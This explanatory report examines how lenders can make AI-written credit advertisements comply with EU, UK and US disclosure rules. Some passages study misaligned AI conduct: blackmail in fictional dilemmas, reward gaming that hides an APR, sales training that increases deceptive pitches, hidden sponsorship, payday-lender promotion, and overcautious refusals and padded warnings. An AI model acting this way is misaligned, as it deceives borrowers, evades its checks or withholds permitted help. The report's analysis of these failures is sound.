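The European Union's second Consumer Credit Directive, 2023/2225, added duties from 20 November 2026, three days before most of the British deletions took effect. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, including many interest-free and very small loans that the 2008 directive left out. It does not cover mortgages.

Article 7 requires advertising to be fair, clear and not misleading, and bans wording that may create false expectations about the availability or cost of credit. Article 8 requires every credit advertisement to carry a clear and prominent warning, "Caution! Borrowing money costs money", or equivalent wording. It also requires an advertisement that mentions an interest rate or any figure for the cost of credit to give standard information, much like the British representative example, which came from the 2008 directive. This information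 includes the borrowing rate and charges, the amount of credit, the APR and, where they apply, the duration, the cash price, any advance payment, the instalments and the total payable. In justified cases, a shorter list is enough if the medium can't display text.

Article 8 also bans three kinds of message. An advertisement may not encourage people to borrow by suggesting that credit would improve their financial situation. It may not state that existing debts, or debts recorded in a credit database, have little or no influence on an application. It may not falsely suggest that credit increases a person's resources, replaces savings or raises living standards. A model asked for an uplifting headline could easily write "Get the life you deserve", which comes close to the third kind.

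Member states may go further and ban advertisements that stress how easy or fast the credit is, that make a discount depend on taking credit, or that offer a grace period of more than three months. Each country also writes the directive into its own law and decides how to word the warning in its own language. A lender therefore needs a separate specification for each country.

The same phrase can have quite different consequences in an advertisement for a fixed-rate personal loan:

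| Phrase | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Personal loans available" | No added disclosures | No added disclosures | Warning |
| "15% APR" | No added disclosures | Representative example | Warning and standard information |
| "Poor credit accepted" | No added disclosures | Representative APR | Warning, and possibly banned |
| "Cash in ten minutes" | No added disclosures | Representative APR, if it is an incentive in context | Warning, and some countries may ban it |

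The general rules against misleading advertising apply in every column.

### Why models repeat repealed rules

A model's training data ends on a certain date, so a model that finished training in the summer of 2026 can't have learned about PS26/24. But even a newer model may repeat the old rules. Lawyers, trade bodies and lenders have written about the British restricted expressions since 2014, and about similar rules before that. Most of those pages are still online, usually with no note that the rule was repealed. The repeal is a few weeks old and takes up a few lines. Training makes frequent patterns more probable, so it strongly favours the old rule.

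Researchers have measured this effect for general facts. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found that models' knowledge of a source often matched versions much older than their developers' announced training cutoff, partly because newly collected web data contained many old pages. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 2, whose training data ran to 2022, mostly answered questions with facts from earlier years, such as 2019. Those models are now old, and current ones can often search the web, but newly collected web data still contains old pages.

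The same problem is harder to notice in advertisements. Nearly all the EU credit advertisements in a model's training data predate the new directive, and many have no warning. The model may be able to recite Article 8 when asked and still write an advertisement that follows the older examples and omits the warning.

A model that follows a repealed duty usually just adds unnecessary words, such as "representative" beside an APR that every customer gets, but one that misses a new duty produces an unlawful text. For the changes of November 2026, outdated knowledge is therefore much more dangerous in France than in the UK.

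A model can also apply new rules too early. If it learned about PS26/24 in November and applied all of it at once, it would stop mentioning possible security three months before the old rule ended.

### Comparing the remedies

The quickest remedy is to supply the current rules at run time, either in the system prompt or through a search. The change takes effect the same day. A short text that the lender's lawyers maintain is a better source than an open web search, which may return a 2015 guide or the April consultation paper, whose list of proposed deletions is easy to mistake for a list of actual ones. In the tax study by Han and colleagues, GPT-6 got about a third of the returns wrong even with web search.

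That text should come from a store of *dated rule versions*, in which each rule has a place, a start date and an end date:

| Rule | Place | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No deposit" only if the customer makes no advance payment | UK | April 2014 | 22 November 2026 |
| Mention security if the lender may require it | UK | April 2014 | 22 February 2027 |
| Mention security if the lender requires it or is likely to | UK | 23 February 2027 | – |
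| Warning that borrowing costs money | EU countries | 20 November 2026 | – |

Code selects the rows that apply to the customer's country and the date, then passes them to both the generator and the checker, so neither needs its own record of when a rule changed. The checker has to run again on live web pages whenever a row starts or ends. The lender should keep expired rows, because an examiner who asks about an advertisement from October 2026 will judge it by October's rules. The store's accuracy depends on the people who maintain it, and a wrong date in one row would affect every text the system writes.

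Retraining is the least suitable way to keep a model up to date with exact rules. PS26/24 left three days between publication and the first changes, too little time to retrain a model and test it properly. Retraining also doesn't reliably erase the old rule, and one set of weights has to serve countries whose rules conflict. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that models learned new facts slowly through fine-tuning and invented more answers as they learned them. Training is more useful for teaching a general habit, such as following the supplied rules when they conflict with familiar advertising, or for fitting a checker to a company's policy, as FinGuard's developers did.

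Whichever remedy the lender chooses, it has to rerun its old tests after each change to the rules, the model or the prompt. Some of the expected answers will be out of date. For a loan with a single rate, a British test that rejects every APR without the word "representative" was right on 22 November but wrong the next day. Instead of deleting such a test, the lender can replace it with a pair that uses two copies of the same advertisement, dated 22 and 23 November. The checker should reject the earlier copy and accept the later one. If it gives both the same result, it is not taking the date into account.

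## Getting a model to write within the rules

A store of dated rules settles what an advertisement must contain on a given day, but the generator still has to write it. Suppose a bank's marketing manager asks for "a short, friendly email to new customers about our card with no annual fee". The card has a variable APR of 22.99% on all transactions and charges a 3% fee on balance transfers and cash advances. "No annual fee" is a trigger term for open-end credit even though it denies a charge, so a lawful email could read:

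> No annual fee. 22.99% variable APR. 3% fee on balance transfers and cash advances.

(The application page behind the email's link needs its own table of terms, under a different section of Regulation Z.)

An email that stopped after the first sentence would look normal to most copywriters, and models are trained on a lot of copy like it. The bank can put the rule in the prompt, train the model in several ways, or have code write the disclosures.

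### Rules in the system prompt

The simplest method is to give the model an instruction such as "If an email mentions an annual fee, even to say there is none, also state the APR, whether it is variable, and any transaction fees." The bank can change this text in minutes, and an examiner can read it. A current model should nearly always comply if this is its only rule, but a real system prompt also covers tone, privacy, other products and much else.

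To test how models cope with more instructions, Jaroslawicz and colleagues (IFScale, 2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified keywords. The strongest models held steady up to a threshold and then declined more sharply, according to the summary in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), which treats the decline as well replicated. With 500 keywords, even the best model included only 68% of them. Those models are now old, and few banks would give a generator 500 rules for one email. But including a keyword is about the easiest kind of rule to follow. The annual fee rule is harder because it applies only to some emails, and the model has to recognize which ones.

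Small failure rates also multiply. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports how often GPT-4o, a model from 2024, followed single instructions. It succeeded 98% of the time at including keywords, 95% at avoiding forbidden ones and 81% at meeting a character count. If the failures are independent, the chance of getting all three right is:

```
0.98 × 0.95 × 0.81 = 0.75
```

Current models follow each instruction more reliably, but a bank may send a lot of email. If a model writes 50,000 separate emails and meets each of six requirements 99.9% of the time, about 300 emails will break at least one.

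The model is more likely to follow the rules if the bank gives it fewer of them. *AGENTIF* (2025) found that models generally performed worse as instructions became longer or contained more constraints, and suggested splitting a long task into several with shorter instructions. For the card email, code can select the few rules on American credit cards and leave out those on mortgages.

### When rules interact

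Advertising rules have conditions and exceptions, so they are harder to follow than keyword tests suggest. *RuleArena* (2024) tested models on airline baggage fees, basketball transfers and taxes. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, then leading models, hardly ever solved the hardest problems. They had trouble combining several rules, and irrelevant information distracted them. Those scores are out of date, but GPT-6's trouble with the tax returns in Han and colleagues' study suggests that models still have this difficulty. *RuleTrek* (2026) adds that tests of this kind usually give the model a simplified description of the case. In a bank, though, the annual fee might be in one file, the transaction fees in another and the current APR in a third.

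The τ-bench tests come closer to a bank's situation. A model acts as a customer service agent that must follow a company's policy while talking to a simulated customer and operating the company's software. Models have nearly solved some versions. LLM Stats lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% on telecom support (*Tau2 Telecom*) and 91.9% on retail (*Tau2 Retail*).

The banking version, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), is much harder. It gives an agent 97 tasks, such as replacing a lost card, at an invented bank with 698 documents about its products and procedures. A typical task requires about 19 of the documents and nine or ten operations in the bank's software. The agent passes a task only if the bank's database ends up in exactly the right state.

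| What the agent received | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the documents the task required | 32.7% | 33.3% | 39.7% |
| All documents as files to search | 25.5% | 15.7% | 24.7% |
| All documents in the prompt | about 12% | about 12% | Not tested |

Models did worse with the whole library pasted in than when they searched it, which is further evidence for giving a generator only the rules that apply. But every model still failed most tasks when it had exactly the right documents.

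Newer models have roughly doubled the best score. On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a separate run of the test, Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. These scores differ by less than one task. The ranking may be missing some of the newest models because the company replaced the test in its overall index in September 2026, according to its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*.

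These tasks are far more complex than writing an email, so the scores are not error rates for advertising, but the pattern of failures is useful. Given the right documents, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.7% of tasks on a single attempt and 26.8% on all four attempts. If it had had the same 39.7% chance of passing every task on each attempt, it would have passed only 2.5% of them four times in a row. It must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never. That is partly good news for a lender, because recurring mistakes are easier to find before launch than random ones.

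Shi and colleagues attribute about 23% of failures to inefficient searches and unwarranted assumptions. For instance, when asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards. Another 4% came from believing customers without checking. One simulated customer claimed the bank had approved all his disputed transactions, and many agents credited the money even though the system showed a dispute still under review. The same mistake could make the card email false. If the bank waives the annual fee only for the first year, the manager's request is wrong, and a generator that doesn't check it will write a false advertisement.

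### Fine-tuning on approved copy

A bank with years of advertisements can fine-tune a model on the ones its lawyers approved, pairing each request with the email the bank sent. The model learns the bank's tone and layout. If the approved emails always give the APR after "No annual fee", it will probably learn to do the same.

The examples show what the lawyers accepted but not why. From a hundred card emails, a model might learn that an APR must follow a mention of the annual fee, or just that this bank's emails end with "22.99%". Both lessons fit the examples, but they lead to different emails when the rate changes, or when the manager asks for an email about a card that "costs nothing to keep in your wallet", a phrase that none of the old emails used. The bank can avoid teaching the old rate by replacing every figure in the examples with a placeholder before training, but new phrases are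 harder to prepare for.

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that a model behaves better when its training examples include the reasons for good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop the company's model Claude Sonnet 4 from taking unethical actions, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then regenerated the transcripts with extra instructions that made the assistant more likely to discuss its ethical reasons, and removed those instructions before training. Training on the best of these sets reduced the rate to about 3%.

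Writing a lawful email is a very different task, but the bank could easily make the same change. It could add a sentence of explanation to each example, such as "This email denies an annual fee, so it must give the APR and the transaction fees", and have its software remove the explanation from the model's emails before sending them.

### Preference training and rewards built from rules

In *preference training*, people or models choose the better of two drafts, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. Developers then use *reinforcement learning* to make the generator more likely to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This method suits qualities that are easier to recognise than to define, such as a friendly tone.

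Training on reviewers' preferences suits the card's disclosures badly. Many reviewers would prefer an email that stopped at "No annual fee" to one that also mentioned 22.99% and a 3% charge. Unless they knew the rule, their choices would train the generator to break it. Kutasov and colleagues found something similar when they used a preference model to select training transcripts, which produced worse results than using a model with explicit instructions about what to reject. They think the preference model had a poor sense of appropriate behaviour in the dilemmas the transcripts covered.

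Developers can instead build the reward from written rules. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu and colleagues at OpenAI broke the behaviour they wanted into small statements that a model could mark true or false, such as whether a refusal contained a brief apology. They combined the marks into a score and added it to the ordinary reward. For the card email, the statements might be:

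- the email mentions the annual fee;
- it gives an APR that matches the product file;
- it describes the rate as variable;
- it gives the 3% fee and what the fee applies to.

If the first statement is true and any of the others is false, the draft loses points. Code can check the figures exactly. This reward applies to anything the generator writes during training, including phrases no lawyer has seen, whereas training on approved copy is limited to emails that already exist.

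The weakness is that the generator learns to satisfy the scorer, which may not measure everything the law requires. If the scorer looks for the APR anywhere in the email, the generator may learn to put it below the unsubscribe link, where it is least likely to put customers off. The email would get a full score, but the APR probably wouldn't be clear and conspicuous. The reward also stops correcting the model once training ends. The bank can report how often the trained model complied on its test requests, but that rate doesn't guarantee that the next email will comply.

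### Reasoning over the policy first

A model can earn high rewards without being able to state the rule it follows. In December 2024 OpenAI introduced *deliberative alignment*, which trains a model to recall a written policy and reason about it before answering. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the central step, in which a capable reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps) receives a request with the relevant policy and produces both its reasoning and a reply. Developers then fine-tune a model on the request, reasoning and reply without showing it the policy, so it has to learn the policy's content. OpenAI followed this with reinforcement learning, using a grader that had access to the policy. It reported that the resulting o1 models resisted more attempts to extract harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests.

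For the card email, the reasoning might run: "A credit card is open-end credit. The email says there is no annual fee, and denying a fee also triggers disclosures. I need to include the APR, say that it is variable, and list the transaction fees." The same steps would probably work for "costs nothing to keep in your wallet", because they depend on what the phrase means. That is the main advantage over copying approved emails. The main drawback is that the model works from memory, so it could recall a repealed version of the rule or apply the closed-end rule by mistake.

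Later researchers have made the method work with fewer resources. *STAR-1* (2025) started from about 41,000 combinations of a request, a category of harm and a policy, and ended with about 1,000 training examples, few enough for a bank's lawyers to review. The 2026 paper trained weaker models on reasoning from stronger ones and found that larger teachers were generally safer. It traces the unsafe behaviour that remains after training to the base model, so teaching a new way of reasoning doesn't necessarily remove that behaviour.

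*Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) describes a variant called Align3 that needs no training. The model plans a helpful answer, applies the safety rules near the end of its reasoning, then checks the plan against all the rules before it answers. This suits exact advertising rules better because their current text stays in the prompt. The paper also tested the common practice of generating several answers and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest. This mainly improved content and did little for safety, probably because the reward model gave more weight to content. A bank that picks the most appealing of ten drafts can expect a similar result.

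Reasoning helps with intricate rules. In the banking test, when GPT-5.2 had the right documents, its score rose from 15.7% without reasoning to 32.7% with extensive reasoning, though it still failed about two thirds of the tasks.

The model's written reasoning is also not a dependable record of why an email came out as it did. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A bank can keep the written reasoning and may learn something from it, but it should judge the email by its text.

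### Whether training carries over

All the training methods depend on the model continuing to behave well when a request differs from its training examples. The two Anthropic publications have opposite implications for whether it will.

Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carries over surprisingly well. Training on a larger set of dilemmas like those in the test cut bad behaviour to about 1%, but the models did less well on broader audits. Training on conversations in which a *user* faced the dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice matched that test result with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and did better on the audits. Lindsey was gloomier in December, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

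Other results from 2026 are mostly encouraging. OpenAI found that rewarding beneficial traits in one domain improved behaviour in seemingly unrelated ones. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the gains from training against ten failures, including deception and flattery, carried over to a test not used in training. Li, Wichers and colleagues showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) that having models read documents about their intended principles before alignment training can influence what carries over. Two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on the documents they had read.

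Neither Kutasov's team nor Lindsey tested detailed speech rules, and their findings apply only partly to credit offers. A model that blackmails a fictional engineer presumably has the information it needs to recognise blackmail as wrong, but one that omits the 3% fee may not have been told about the fee, or may not have connected "no annual fee" with the rule. Better character can't supply a missing number, but it could matter when the model has to choose between asking for the number and inventing one, or when the manager says, "Take out the APR, it looks ugly."

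The finding about narrow training is less worrying for a bank than for Anthropic. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for some narrow problems, such as a particular method of tricking a model. The annual fee rule is at least as narrow, so a bank can reasonably train a model on it directly. But given Lindsey's warning, the bank shouldn't assume that a model trained on card emails will apply the rule in chat or by phone. It would need training examples from each channel, and test requests kept out of training.

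The standards of success differ too. Cutting bad behaviour in the fictional dilemmas from 22% to about 1% is a good result in alignment research, but if 1% of 50,000 card emails lacked the APR, the bank would have sent 500 unlawful advertisements.

### Templates with coded figures

The bank can get a firmer promise by not letting the model write the disclosures at all. In a template, code fills the regulated parts from the product file and the model writes the rest:

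```
Subject    [model]
Opening    [model: up to 60 words, no figures, no mention of fees or rates]
Claim      "No annual fee."
           code: only if the fee is zero in every year
Terms      "{apr}% variable APR. {fee}% fee on balance
            transfers and cash advances."
           code: always, directly after the claim
Closing    [model: one sentence, same limits as the opening]
```

The manager's request now produces the three required sentences every time, in the same order and position. If the bank waives the fee only for the first year, code leaves out the no-fee claim, whatever the request said. When the rate changes, the next email has the new rate without any retraining. Of these methods, only this one lets the bank tell an examiner that every email will include these terms, provided the product file is right and the software works.

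The promise covers only the coded parts. In the opening, the model might write "Enjoy a card that never charges you a penny". A simple filter would pass that line because it contains no figure and doesn't use the words "fee" or "rate", but the 3% charge makes it false. The system therefore has to run both the specification's trigger rule and a checker on the finished email.

For this American card, always printing the terms also means that nobody has to decide whether a phrase in the opening triggers the disclosure requirement, because the email includes the disclosures either way. This adds one line of text. The same policy would be clumsier in Britain, where an advertiser who volunteers an APR must add the full representative example.

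Templates are harder to use in conversation. A customer might ask a chatbot in one message whether the card has an annual fee, how it compares with another card, and what happens if she pays late. The model can insert a marker where the card's terms should go, and code can replace the marker with approved text. But the disclosures then depend again on the model, which has to insert the marker at the right time and for the right card. The bank could instead have code add the terms whenever a reply names a card, though this would cause some repetition.

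The three coded sentences look the same in every email, and some marketing managers will also complain about that. The model still writes the subject line and the opening, which readers are most likely to notice. Prompts, fine-tuning and preference training are all useful for those parts, where a mistake in tone isn't usually illegal.

### Too much caution

Penalising a model only for violations may make it useless, because its safest response to the manager's request is to refuse, since a refusal cannot omit an APR. Early safety training had this effect. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues built XSTest, a test of 250 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and Llama 2 flatly refused 38% of them. Current models are much better at telling such questions from dangerous ones, but a lender that trains its own generator could recreate the problem.

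A milder form of overcorrection is to replace "No annual fee" with "Great value". The new wording is lawful without any disclosures, and it deprives customers of a true and useful fact. A model could also keep the claim and surround it with warnings:

> No annual fee. Subject to approval. Terms may change. Please borrow responsibly. This is not financial advice. Other fees may apply. 22.99% variable APR. Consult a professional before making financial decisions.

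This email contains the APR, but only after five sentences of padding. It also replaces the 3% fee with the vague "Other fees may apply", which doesn't meet the requirement. The FTC complained of the same kind of burial in Ramey's television advertisement, which had eleven lines of credit terms. Even accurate extra information doesn't reliably help, as the note about loan length in the FCA's experiment showed.

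The remedy is to measure both kinds of error. Mu and colleagues used an F1 score that counted unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. Their model trained with rule-based rewards scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human feedback. A bank's specification can list the permitted disclosures for each product and treat any other disclaimer as a fault. The bank's training and test requests should include lawful phrases that need no disclosures. "Charge it - you won't be billed until May" is a good test for credit cards, because a generator that adds an APR to everything will fail it.

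Refusals can also create legal trouble. If a chatbot avoids anything related to age and tells a 71-year-old customer that it can't discuss credit with her, its reply comes close to the discouragement that Regulation B prohibits, even though it contains no rate or false claim.

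## When the model is also rewarded for selling

A bank wants its card email both to be lawful and to bring in customers. Clicks, applications and sales are easy to count, so many marketing systems adjust their copy to get more of them. Those adjustments can favour misleading copy even if nobody at the bank wants it.

### How selection favours the missing fee

Developers can tune a model that writes ad copy by reinforcement learning, with customers' responses as the reward. Meta trained AdLlama on the past performance of advertisements and tested it for ten weeks in 2024 on 34,849 US advertisers, according to *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Meta had barred credit advertisers from its generative tools a few months earlier, so the test probably included few loans. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025)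 defines the goal as maximising the generated text's click-through rate (clicks divided by views) minus that of the human-written text, with no term for whether the text is true.

The other way is to publish several versions, keep the one that performs best and ask the model for more like it, which doesn't change the model's weights. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) gives a prompt for this that contains the current best text, a request for five alternatives and the instruction "Try to beat the current best."

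Take the $299 car loan again, with the $500 fee due at signing, and two headlines:

> A: No money down except a $500 fee, $299 a month for 60 months, 8.72% APR.
>
> B: No money down, $299 a month for 60 months, 8.72% APR.

Both pass the trigger rule, although B hides the fee. Suppose the dealer shows each headline 100,000 times, with these invented results:

| | A, with the fee | B, without the fee |
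|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 2,000 | 2,600 |
| Sales | 200 | 208 |

B gets 30% more clicks. Some of the people who click leave when they discover the fee, but others have already chosen a car and pay the fee anyway, so B also leads to slightly more sales.

A system that keeps the best performer drops A after this one test. Its next prompt gives the model B as the version to outperform, so the five new versions will probably omit the fee too.

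Reinforcement learning gets there more gradually. Suppose the generator starts by leaving out the fee in 10% of its headlines, purely by chance. In a simple form of training, each round multiplies the share of each kind of headline by its reward, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%. After *n* rounds:

```
share of B = 0.1 × 1.3^n / (0.9 + 0.1 × 1.3^n)

n = 10:  61%
n = 20:  95%
```

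If the dealer rewards sales instead of clicks, the factor falls from 1.3 to 1.04. B's share is then only 20% after 20 rounds, but it is still rising. The result changes only if the measure also counts what customers do after they learn the truth. For example, if 5% of B's buyers cancelled over the fee, B would be left with about 198 sales and A would win.

No one asked for a misleading headline. The manager asked for more clicks, the model varied its wording, and customers responded to what they could see.

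### Training a model to win simulated sales

The best-known experiment on this effect is in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. Each model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 products, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played the customers from short character sketches, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. They then fine-tuned each model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

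The model had instructions to stay true to the product description. GPT-4o then graded pitches for another 1,024 products, looking for deceptive or unfair claims. In the table, a win rate of 50% means the trained model sold no better than the untrained one.

| Model and training | Win rate against untrained model | Deceptive pitches before | Deceptive pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
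| Qwen, winning pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, winning pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the description did not mention the material. A model writing loan ads could similarly add "no fees" when the product file doesn't mention fees.

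The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different versions of the training. The 14% rise amounts to only about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. El and Zou ran the grader three times, and its results for the untrained Llama ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, a wider gap than the rise itself. Qwen became more deceptive while hardly selling any better, so the link between sales and deception is weaker than the summary suggests.

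The only replication so far appears to be El and Zou's own, which described the simulated customers by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. When the training included customers' comments, Llama's share of deceptive pitches rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and this time the share was higher in each of the three grader runs than in any of the three for the untrained model. Qwen made its largest sales gain, winning 57.8% of contests, but its increase in deception was too small to distinguish from the grader's own variation.

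El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices. This supports the claim that training made the pitches more persuasive, but the participants did not judge whether the pitches were honest. People checked only 20 of the grader's verdicts on sales pitches and agreed with 18. El and Zou also acknowledge that real buyers may know enough to reject an invented feature. The products were electronics, so there was no APR or loan fee to leave out.

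Other simulations had similar results. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), a model played a salesperson over three rounds of conversation, and adjusting it towards honesty generally reduced its sales. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports strategic deception among bargaining agents and warns about training agents to maximise financial gain.

A model might also make a false claim out of ignorance. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces a test that first confirms that the model can state the truth, then measures its honesty when it has a reason to lie. The FTC can find an ad deceptive even if the advertiser didn't mean to mislead, so the difference between ignorance and lying matters less to a regulator than to the lender's engineers. They can fix ignorance with better product data, but not a learned habit of leaving out fees.

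### Assistants told to favour a sponsor

A model can favour the seller without being trained to sell. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models with a system prompt that encouraged but did not require them to favour sponsoring airlines. When a sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as a similar alternative, 18 of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

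In another test, the customer asked to book an unsponsored flight, and many models brought up the sponsored one anyway. When they did, they hid its price in 21% of cases on average and its sponsorship in 65%. The researchers found no false statements about the flights themselves, so a checker that only compared figures with the product data would have found nothing wrong.

The test closest to credit was about payday loans, which are small, short-term and very expensive. A customer in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit.

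| Model | Recommended the costlier flight | Hid the sponsorship | Promoted a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | Over 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

Claude Opus 4.5 almost never promoted the lender, but it was among the worst at disclosing sponsorship. A lender therefore can't assume that a model that does well on one of these tests will do well on another. Hiding sponsorship could also be illegal. Wu and colleagues cite a 2020 FTC complaint against LendEDU, a loan-comparison website, when discussing rankings that look objective but depend on undisclosed payments.

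*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten open-weight models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the others did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts come from a keyword search, which would also count a reply that warned against payday loans. The team read 30 replies and estimated that such errors were below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish a rate that low. The figures for hidden sponsorship are even less certain, because GPT-4o found it in 33% of the same 1,000 replies and an open-weight judge found it in 5%.

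The two studies show that a mild commercial instruction can change which product a model recommends and can lead it to recommend a harmful loan. Neither study measured whether the assistant gave credit disclosures such as a loan's APR or fees, and neither tested credit cards. Both predate the current GPT, Claude and Gemini models.

An experiment with real shoppers suggests that this kind of steering works. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose a book from it.

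| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, original descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

The labels made no statistically significant difference. People probably take more care over a loan than over a free book, but they also have more to lose, and many know less about loans than about books. The result suggests that disclosing an assistant's commission on credit cards, which New York regulators are now asking about, may not be enough to protect customers.

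### A deployed copywriter with policy checks

Companies that use models to write advertisements report fewer problems. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (Liu, Haque and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Amazon that writes search advertisements from current product data. Code rejects any text containing "sale", "discounts" or "clearance", because these words could mislead people about prices. Human reviewers accepted 97.21% of 150,000 texts. About 14% of their rejections were for exaggerated claims, which is roughly 580 texts, or one in 260 of those reviewed.

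In a live test on 10,000 search terms, the new advertisements got 8% more clicks on phones and 9% more on computers than template-based ones. The paper's abstract describes this as a higher click-through rate, but the change in that rate was not statistically significant. Most of the extra clicks came because the search engine showed the advertisements more often, so the test does not show that the new wording was more persuasive to the people who saw it.

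The team also didn't report whether customers understood the offers, complained or returned what they bought. The reviewers checked relevance, tone and exaggeration, but not credit terms. Most importantly, Amazon's generator was an ordinary Claude model that was prompted but not trained on clicks, so the results can't show whether the word filter would work on a model rewarded for getting past it.

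Sales results still influenced the generator. After an earlier live test, the team found that successful advertisements tended to contain the search term and a call to action such as "Buy Now", and changed the system to favour both. Those changes are harmless, but a marketing team could just as easily notice that successful loan advertisements don't mention fees, and change its system to leave them out.

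The system's automatic evaluator agreed with the human reviewers on 89.57% of texts, whereas a program that approved every text would have agreed on 97.21%. The evaluator approved more than half of the texts that the reviewers rejected.

### Comparing the remedies

A lender that wants both sales and compliance has four main options. No experiment appears to have compared them on credit offers, and much of the case for each is therefore inferred from the car loan example and related studies.

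**A hard filter** discards any text that fails the compliance check, however well it might sell. Amazon's system uses one in production. The filter's effect depends heavily on whether it runs during training or only afterwards. Suppose it catches 90% of headlines that omit the fee, but the dealer applies it only after training on clicks has raised their share to 95%. About two thirds of the headlines that get through will still omit the fee. If the filter runs during training and a rejected headline gets no reward, the average reward for B, which omits the fee, falls to 0.26 clicks per 100 views, against 2.0 for A, and B soon disappears.

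Reducing the reward for offers that the filter flags works if the filter's misses are random. If it always misses a particular phrase, such as "Drive home with your wallet shut", offers containing that phrase keep their full reward, and training will make the model use it more often.

**A penalty in the reward** lowers the score of a text that breaks a rule. B attracts 0.6 more clicks per 100 views than A, so if the checker catches B half the time, the penalty must be worth more than 1.2 clicks per 100 views to make B score lower on average. A catchier unlawful headline could still attract enough clicks to outweigh the penalty, so a penalty is a poor choice for exact rules, which apply however profitable the advertisement is. It may suit matters of degree, such as tone. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, described earlier, worked for safety training, but there they did not compete with a reward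 for sales. El and Zou suggest checking for deception during training but did not test this.

A related idea is to make dishonesty expensive for the seller. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) supplemented the ratings in a simulated online market with warrants, which give honest sellers a cost advantage. Deception fell almost to zero when sellers faced higher platform fees or financial distress, but it fell less when the pressure directly reduced their profit margins.

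**Testing only approved variants.** Lawyers approve perhaps ten headlines, and the software learns which sells best but can't write new ones. The lender may not lose much, since *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* found in simulated scoring that one round of rewriting improved the texts and further rounds added little. The closest evidence on customers comes from Salvi and colleagues, whose chatbot had much less influence when it had to use the original book descriptions.

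The software will still pick the approved headline that makes the most money from readers' misunderstanding, so the lawyers need to be comfortable with any of the ten becoming the only one in use. In Britain, they also need to consider who responds to each headline, because a different mix of borrowers can change the representative APR.

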